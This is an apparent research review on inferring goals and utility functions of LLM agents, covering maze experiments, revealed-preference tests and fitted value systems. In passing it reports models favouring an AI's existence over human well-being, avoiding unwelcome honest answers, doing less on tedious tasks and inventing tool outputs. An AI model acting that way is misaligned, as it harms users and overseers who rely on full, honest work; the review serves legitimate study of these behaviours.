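The best-fitting model predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with a probability of exactly 80%, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions. At β = 2, the model's predictions are so overconfident that assigning 50% to each action would predict the mouse's behaviour better.

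The algorithm finds the best β by raising it when the agent gets more utility than the model predicts and lowering it when the agent gets less. Fitting β makes the score independent of the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would improve the log score for a perfect mouse from 0.13 to 0.018, although the mouse would behave as before. When the algorithm fits β, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged.

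A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have a MEG score of 0.69, since the cheese's position predicts its moves just as well. An agent that can't affect a utility function scores zero for that function. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from long and short tasks can't be compared. Ten choices among four actions, for example, allow up to 13.9 nats.

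Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Suppose the cheese was on the right in nine runs out of ten, and a mouse always turned right without looking. Its MEG for getting cheese would be 0.37 nats, almost twice the first mouse's, even though the rule "turns right" would predict its behaviour perfectly.

When an agent's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and keep the one with the highest MEG. They tried this with simulated agents in a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They also tested optimal agents while widening the goal region from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell because more policies did well by that reward, but the search still found high MEG for a narrower goal. The agents always headed for the nearest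 goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their paths better than the reward they were optimising.

This illustrates the difference between predicting an agent's behaviour and finding its real goal. The narrower goal would give wrong predictions if the agent started somewhere else and a different square was nearest. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the situations in which they measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

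MEG's algorithm chooses β using the same behaviour it then scores, so MEG isn't a test on held-out data either. This matters little when the utility function is known, because fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The risk is greater when the utility function is chosen from a flexible class. If utility can depend directly on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For a coding agent, it would be better to define utility over test results or the state of the repository.

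### Separating effort from ability

An LLM may fail a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't apply the abilities it has. MEG gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring the model's abilities first. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

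where each $R$ is an average result on the task. $R_{\text{random}}$ comes from choosing at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its measured abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 16.8 cm, and it actually builds 16.2 cm. Its score is then 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best.

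All the tasks used three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy tool, then build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
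| Plan and execute | Divide the blocks and build the towers, while the environment changes some actions and inserts irrelevant text | Listing, evaluating, selecting and building arrangements |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, divide them and build the towers | All of these |

To estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$ for information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times, each time adding one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, picking the two blocks that looked tallest, and recording the tower's true height.

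They queried eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even these two seemed to fall short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The main cause was that the models took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built its towers without taking them.

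Everitt and colleagues tested whether the longer conversation explained the shortfall by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its measured abilities would allow.

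We can also read $R_{\text{capable}}$ as a forecast from a rational-agent model, which assumes that the agent fully uses its measured abilities to pursue the stated goal. This forecast was too optimistic for most LLMs whenever they had to measure blocks, and the errors were all in the same direction. But the LLMs ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues recorded how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. An observer could therefore use an LLM's shortfall on one task to help correct the forecast for another.

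A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and taking more measurements conflicts with both. An observer who assumed that the model also prefers to take fewer measurements could describe the same behaviour as fully rational. Measuring abilities separately reduces this ambiguity between goals and planning, but only for the goal in the prompt.

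The models tested are also several generations behind those of late 2026, and they ran without scaffolds beyond the basic exchange of actions and replies. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure like this can be objective. Some of their objections are technical. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

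MacDermott and colleagues' proof that an agent scores zero for anything it can't affect seems to deal with these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese, though they grant that Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for ability could help. But zero is the right score for prediction, because knowing that a mouse wants cheese doesn't help predict what it will do where there is none. To find out whether it wants cheese, one has to put it in another maze.

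Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The mouse's score depends on which of these goals the researcher writes down, and there is no obvious place to stop refining the description.

When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The usual causal diagrams don't cover this case, because they assume that the rest of the world doesn't respond to the agent's strategy. Game-theoretic methods can handle it, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Anyone trying to predict a team of LLM agents would face the same problem.

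Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. They accept that such measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions clearly, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. No direct reply to them seems to have been published.

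Their conclusion is a much weaker objection to prediction than to the idea that each model has one true level of goal-directedness. Once a researcher has fixed the candidate goals, the actions to predict and the test situations, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same log score. Choosing "this piece of cheese" or "any cheese" as the goal affects the forecast only if the two goals predict different moves in those situations, and then the data can favour one. The score still can't be carried over to untested situations where the two goals predict different moves.

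### An LLM in mazes of varying difficulty

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of one LLM against optimal behaviour. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to reach the goal square of a maze in as few steps as possible. At every step, the model received the whole maze as text and chose to move up, down, left or right.

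The mazes had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze with no loops. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times in each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest paths.

The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Accuracy also fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The model tends to go towards the goal, and a good first prediction is that it will take a shortest path.

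Turning that into calibrated probabilities is harder. In these mazes a wrong move adds at most two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, whatever the size of the maze. A Boltzmann policy with a single β therefore predicts about the same accuracy at every size. If its predictions matched the overall average accuracy of 87%, they would be about 10 percentage points too low for the smallest mazes and 8 too high for the largest.

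The effect of walls fits a Boltzmann policy better. In an open area, two of the four moves are often equally good, but in a corridor only one is, so a random move is more likely to be wrong. With β = 1.5 and one unit of utility per step, the policy takes an optimal move 95% of the time in the open area and 67% in the corridor. Arghal and colleagues found roughly this pattern. To explain the effect of maze size as well, an observer would need a β that falls as mazes grow, or a model of limited search.

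The researchers also rotated each maze by 90 degrees, reflected it, transposed it, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of mazes, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of performance. This is evidence against simple rules such as "the model prefers to go right". However, the tests compared overall performance, so they could miss a change in where the model makes mistakes if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

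### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the mazes. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. Another version had a key but no door. A final version had two equally short routes with a useless key on one, and the researchers compared it with the same maze without the key.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
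|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The model fetched the key whenever it needed one. In the maze where the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer who attributed only the stated goal to the model would be right about 97% of the moves but would not anticipate the detours, which may be the behaviour someone most wants to predict.

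When two routes were equally long, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. A model that only minimised the number of steps would have no reason to favour that route. The result suggests a preference for keys, but the evidence would be stronger if it included how often the model took the same route with no key on it. The lower success rate with the key is weak evidence, since the difference is about four runs in a hundred.

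Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress. But the model may instead have drifted towards useless keys because it gave too much weight to part of the prompt. The prompt included instructions on how keys and doors work, with emphasis on picking up the key before opening a door, even when there was no door. If these instructions caused the attraction, deleting them should remove it, whereas an association learned in training should remain.

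An observer could describe either case by assuming a small bonus for collecting keys. This would improve predictions in these mazes, but the observer still wouldn't know whether to expect similar detours with another prompt.

### Mistakes that a faulty belief might explain

A move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. They then computed the best moves for the map the probes predicted.

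On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is modest. One or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map, so a move that is wrong in the real maze will often be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real maze did. About 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87% in the real maze. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually optimal in the real maze.

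The researchers got better agreement when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. But each added position gives a move another chance to count as optimal, so this improvement is hard to interpret.

When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the maze that the agent hadn't yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, also backtracked and went towards known dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether this behaviour came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal, so they used fully visible mazes and left the problem for later. An agent that explores a repository or the web nearly always has a partial view too, because it sees only what its tools have returned so far.

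### Fitting values to the model's own choices

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from GPT-OSS-20B's moves, whereas researchers supplied the goal in the experiments described so far. The data came from 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total, in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a locked door.

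They described each state $s$ by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ taken from the model's internal activity, and assumed that the state's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, $g(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. An action $a$ has the same value as the state $T(s,a)$ it leads to, and a Boltzmann policy turns these values into predictions.

They set β to 1, fitted the weights $\theta$ to the model's choices in some states, and predicted its choices in others. They did this separately for moves the model had to make immediately and moves it made after reasoning.

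The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing at random among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. But the forced moves were unevenly spread over the four directions, so always predicting the most common one would beat 25%, and might well beat 29.2%. The 45.2% result is more encouraging, although it also lacks a comparison with a simple rule.

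Okcu and colleagues ran a control in a separate four-room maze. The same method predicted 45.4% of held-out moves when they fitted it to the LLM's choices, and 96.0% when they fitted it to optimal choices. So the features contain enough information to represent a good route, and the method can find it. Some of the difference must come from randomness, since the LLM sampled its outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and an optimal planner gives the same answer every time.

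How we should judge the 45.2% depends on how random the decisions were. The maze has only 142 valid states, so there are more than 20 decisions per state on average, which is probably enough to estimate a rough noise ceiling. Without that estimate, it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could remove.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues also asked whether the model's moves fit its own apparent beliefs and values. They used probes to estimate a probability distribution $q$ over the states it might take itself to be in. The belief-action gap for a chosen action $a$ is

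$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best single action given its beliefs. In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. If the agent could learn its exact state before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34. The gap excludes this further 1.39, which the agent loses because it is uncertain about its state.

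Across all decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. In states that were not in the probes' training data, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, with the probes' accuracy in identifying the agent's exact square falling from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

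Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and the values after reasoning predicted the model's moves better. Better-fitting values tend to produce a smaller gap, because they rate the chosen action more highly. The two sets of values may also be on different scales, although the gap still fell at the other settings of β the researchers tried.

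The model may not act on the decoded beliefs. It could see the whole maze, and it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door. In three cases it walked into a wall although it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked, so a false belief about the wall would not explain those moves well.

The model's written reasoning had a much clearer effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The maze stayed the same, so no move became better or worse, and an observer who computes values from the maze alone can't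 predict these switches.

Beliefs did help with one forecast, which was when the model, partway through its reasoning, was about to abandon an optimal move. The researchers scored the forecasts by average precision, a ranking measure that suits rare events, on which random guesses would score 0.066. A baseline that used the model's progress and current preferences scored 0.273 on held-out runs. Adding the model's answers about walls, the key and the door raised this to 0.334.

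### Why one-step values are a limited test

The one-step method in Okcu and colleagues' study assigns a value to each state directly, without planning, so its weights have to reflect the goal, the route and any habits of the model together. A full inverse planner would instead calculate the value of each square from the maze layout and a candidate goal, such as reaching the exit or collecting keys.

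Suppose the agent always goes round the left side of a wall when both sides are equally short. The one-step method can fit this by giving higher values to the squares on the left. A planner whose only goal is to reach the exit would give each side equal probability. The one-step method will predict the agent better in this maze, but its values don't explain why the agent goes left.

If someone moved the exit, the planner could recompute every value from the same goal. The one-step method would need new internal activity from the LLM in the new maze, and the weights from the old maze might not suit that activity. Okcu and colleagues held out states but used the same layout throughout, so their test doesn't show whether the inferred values would transfer to a new one.

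Each feature list has 8,640 numbers taken from inside the model, and the activity after reasoning may already contain information about the move the model has chosen. Methods that observe only behaviour wouldn't have this advantage. The score of 45.2% therefore doesn't show whether a full inverse planner would do better or worse. GPT-OSS-20B made optimal moves 98.7% of the time in Arghal and colleagues' key-and-door maze, which suggests that planning from the stated goal would be a strong competitor, at least in mazes that are easy for the model.

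### Closer to working agents

A small experiment in *Bellman Language Models* (2026) is closer to software work and uses much newer models. It simulates a coding agent in a world with 46 reachable states, where each move takes time and has uncertain results. The world is small enough that the researchers could compute a table of the best move for each state. Following the table took an average of 29.94 minutes per task.

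They then gave Claude models a one-page description of the task and asked them to choose a move in each state. Claude Opus 5.5, answering quickly, agreed with the table in 54% of states. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, agreed in 59% after reasoning about what each move would reveal. For either model, an observer who knew the goal and predicted the optimal move would have been wrong in more than 40% of states.

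Yet following the models' choices took only 32.96 and 32.21 minutes, about 10% and 8% longer than the best table. Most of the disagreements must have added little time or occurred in states that the agent seldom reached. This would be expected under a Boltzmann policy, which allows many mistakes where they make little difference. A rational-agent model could therefore predict how long such an agent takes much better than it predicts which command the agent runs next.

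When Claude Opus 5.5 only estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and ordinary code did the planning, the resulting table was as fast as the one computed from the true probabilities. The model's estimates were therefore good enough for optimal decisions, and its mistakes came from not making full use of them when it chose moves directly. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines a similar question about the values inside LLM agents, using a partially observed navigation task and a web task in which the available actions change with the situation.

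*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes, as a baseline, the nearest thing to a full inverse planner observing a tool-using LLM agent. An LLM controlled a simulated household robot through high-level tools, on chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. Several methods predicted its last tool call before the one that ended the run. That baseline, AutoToM, asks an LLM to propose what the agent might believe and want, then uses Bayesian inverse planning to find the most likely action. The researchers' own method, which explains behaviour with short computer programs instead of goals, was more accurate.

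That test is narrow. It covers one step near the end of each run. The methods had to predict only which high-level tool came next, because AutoToM needs a fixed list of actions and a coding agent can write any command. Jha and colleagues also scored the methods by accuracy, which doesn't show whether AutoToM's probabilities were calibrated.

No published study seems to have run a full inverse planner on a tool-using LLM agent and scored the calibration of its predictions. Gelpí and colleagues used Bayesian inference on an LLM's choices, but that agent only chose meals and had no tools. Arghal and colleagues report a calibration error, which compares how often their agent chose an action with how often that action was optimal. This measures whether the agent's consistency is a sign that it is right, but not whether an observer's predictions about the agent are calibrated.

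Mazes would be an easy place to start. A researcher could fit a step cost, a bonus for keys and a value of β to an LLM's moves in some mazes, then use these values to predict the probability of each move in others. Running the LLM many times in each new maze would show how often it makes each move, which the researcher could compare with the predictions.

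## Choice experiments that test for a single utility function

In a maze, anyone who knows the goal can compute the best move, but many of an LLM agent's choices have no correct answer, such as how much extra to pay for a shorter flight. Researchers test whether a model's choices in such cases are consistent enough to come from one utility function. If they aren't, there is no fixed goal for inverse planning to infer. Even if they are, the function must also predict what the model does in other settings, and that test has proved harder to pass.

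### What consistent choices look like

Choices fit a utility function only if they are transitive, meaning that an agent that picks A over B and B over C must also pick A over C. An agent with cyclic preferences is easy to exploit, because a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back to the option it started with.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this idea to spending. An agent that buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much. GARP requires that such purchases not contradict each other, so if a chain of them ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, the agent must never buy y when x is cheaper.

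Suppose a coding agent has 12 credits a day for code searches and test runs, and the prices change overnight.

| | Price of a search | Price of a test run | The agent buys | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 searches, 5 test runs | 9 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 5 searches, 2 test runs | 9 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's bundle and kept 3 credits, so each purchase implies that it preferred the bundle it bought to the other one. No utility function that rises with every extra search and test run fits both purchases.

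The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are. To compute it, one counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the choices satisfy GARP, so fully consistent choices score 1. Here it is 0.75, because each rejected bundle cost 9 of the 12 credits the agent spent.

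Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why economists rely on GARP. Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. An agent whose choices satisfy GARP therefore can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same choices. Andrews stresses, though, that such an agent could still have a terrible objective.

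### High scores on two-good tests

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on four later models. In the risk task, the model split 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and only one account, picked at random, paid out. In the sharing task, it split the points between itself and another agent. Each model did 100 runs of each task, with 25 rounds per run.

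| | CCEI, risk | CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Range of averages for people | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, scored lower when all 25 rounds were in one prompt and when they had to choose from a list of splits instead of giving an open answer. Personas defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation had no significant effect on any model's score. Andrews cites a conflicting result from Wen (2025), in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced GARP compliance. Different models or tasks might explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have resolved it.

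A model's score can also stay the same when its goal changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that personas did change what the models chose in other games, which measured traits such as generosity and appetite for risk. A model could maximise one utility function as an economist and another as a nurse, and score 1 both times.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much the same with emotions. They tested models on the standard axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity and requirements about choices between gambles. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, and prompts that told models to feel an emotion reduced compliance only modestly. Yet Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, normally took a gamble whenever its expected value was higher than the sure payment, but almost never gambled when prompted to feel fear.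 A utility function fitted to its choices under the neutral prompt would have predicted its choices under the fear prompt very badly, although its choices were fairly consistent under each prompt.

High scores are also easy to get. An agent that chose bundles at random along the two budget lines in the coding example would contradict itself only one time in nine. With 25 budgets, luck is a poor explanation for a high score, and random choosers did score significantly lower than all four models. But simple rules still satisfy GARP, such as always spending half the money on each good or spending everything on whichever good is cheaper. Andrews suggests that tests with more goods and budgets would be more demanding, and they are cheap to run on language models.

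GARP tests also check consistency within one context at a time. Andrews recommends keeping the model's role fixed during a test, because it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. But an agent may have to read code, search the web and write an email in a single multi-step task. A CCEI of 1 in a budgeting exercise gives little reason to expect that one utility function will describe the agent's choices across all three activities.

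### Utilities fitted to hundreds of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility function that covers far more than two goods. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the descriptions in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the two options in both orders and combined the answers.

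They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean from one question to the next. Under this model, the LLM picks outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d$ is the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, $s^2$ is the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for $x$ is one unit higher than the mean for $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the predicted probability of picking $x$ is 84%. The model is close to a Boltzmann policy with two options, except that some outcomes can be noisier than others.

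Larger models expressed more confident preferences, which formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they scale, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing an AI's existence above human well-being.

The fitted utilities predict new answers to the same kind of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applied the method to seven newer models, using four sets of outcomes. Three sets were about saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and set. This is strong evidence of a stable ranking within this format.

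### How much of the ranking comes from the format

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models used these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The study didn't retest the 500 outcomes ranked in *Utility Engineering*, so it doesn't show that those rankings are meaningless, but it suggests that forced choices can make weak preferences look decisive.

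The order of the options matters too. A model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between all the options once researchers swap their order and combine the answers. If it then merely learned to read both options, it would seem to develop preferences.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give some evidence of this effect. They had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and found a strong position bias in several of them. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67 for questions taken mostly from Quora, and −0.60 when they excluded the models with the strongest position bias. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

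Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. The cause matters for prediction, though, because an observer can predict choices that depend only on position without a utility function.

The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are also hard to connect to an agent's actions. To predict whether a coding agent will run the tests before submitting, an observer would need to know which outcomes the agent expects from each action, and few of its actions would affect outcomes such as global poverty or whether it owns a parrot.

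### Asking for prices instead of choices

A ranking is enough to predict choices when the outcomes are certain. An agent planning under uncertainty also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, for example to decide whether a 90% chance of the better flight is worth an extra $40. Boltzmann policies also need these magnitudes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models give consistent magnitudes in dollars.

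Ford and colleagues gave the models a description of what a person likes and asked them to estimate what things were worth to that person. In one kind of question, the models estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they saw two items with their listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to find both offers equally good.

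For example, a model might say that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $380, A leaves the traveller $100 better off and B leaves the traveller $120 better off. The model should therefore say that B could cost $20 more before the two offers were equal. If it says instead that B would have to be $30 cheaper, its two answers favour different flights. In general, for item $x$ at price $p$ and item $y$ at price $q$, one utility function $U$ has to satisfy

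$$\text{price change} = [U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p].$$

A second check uses a third offer, M. The price change from A to M plus the price change from M to B should equal the price change from a direct comparison of A and B.

Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. The table shows how often each check failed by more than the variation between repeated answers could explain.

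| Model | Separate valuations disagree with the direct comparison | The two favour opposite offers | Going through a third offer disagrees with the direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

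Qwen's low figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. For hotels, the best-fitting utility function missed Qwen's average answers by 45% of the price, the largest error for any model. Its answers probably varied so much between repeats that fewer of the contradictions could be detected.

No model's answers fitted one utility function for all the sets of questions, but the best-fitting function was often a good approximation. Its typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, so an observer could still predict choices between flights that differ greatly in value. For hotels, the typical error was 19% to 45%.

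This result is compatible with the rarity of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank items consistently and still be inconsistent about how much it prefers one to another. *Utility Engineering* also measured the model's own preferences, whereas Ford and colleagues asked the model to work out a described person's preferences, as a booking agent has to. They assumed that money is worth the same to the person whatever else they buy, and they did not compare the model with people, who also contradict themselves when they state prices.

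The check with a third offer is the most relevant to multi-step tasks, because a planner adds up values over many steps. In a small extra test, Ford and colleagues split four gradual changes, each in a single feature, into increasing numbers of steps. For every model, the sum over the steps was further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Four examples can't establish a general trend, but they are a reason not to calculate the value of a long plan by adding up a model's judgements of its parts.

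### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Most of these studies ask what a model would prefer, and nothing follows from the answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the models had to start on whichever task they chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues ran three experiments:

- Models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, with the long one exactly twice the length. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
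- Models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from Quora, and 20 "leisure" questions designed to prompt the sort of text that models produce when they can write about anything.
- Models chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI compiled. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens without telling the models in advance.

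The models generally picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger for more capable models. Nearly all of them preferred the leisure questions to the other types. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time.

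Some of these labels may not describe what the models respond to. For example, an LLM wrote the leisure questions, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so the real preference may be partly for the style of the text. The difference would matter when predicting how a model treats a clumsily written question on an abstract topic.

The tedium result suggests that an agent with 160 records to check by hand may check only a sample. But in the experiment either length was acceptable, and no user had asked for the longer one. The choices therefore show what a model does when it is allowed to do less, but not whether it would skip part of the work it was assigned.

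Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative in tone, and different models favoured similar topics. With a command line and web search, they behaved much less alike than a reader of the essays would have expected. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

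### Preferences that don't affect the work

If a model has a real preference for an outcome, it should work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. For each model, a panel of LLM judges compared work done for an outcome in the top third of that model's fitted ranking with work done for one in the bottom third. The judges did not know which outcome went with which piece.

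| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort vs no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could evidently do better work, since pleas for effort improved it, and they took the sponsor's plans into account, since harmful ones made the work worse. The simplest explanation is that the fitted utilities describe little beyond how the models answer comparison questions. Alternatively, the models may have doubted that the sponsor would really pay, or thought that extra effort would hardly change their chances of winning.

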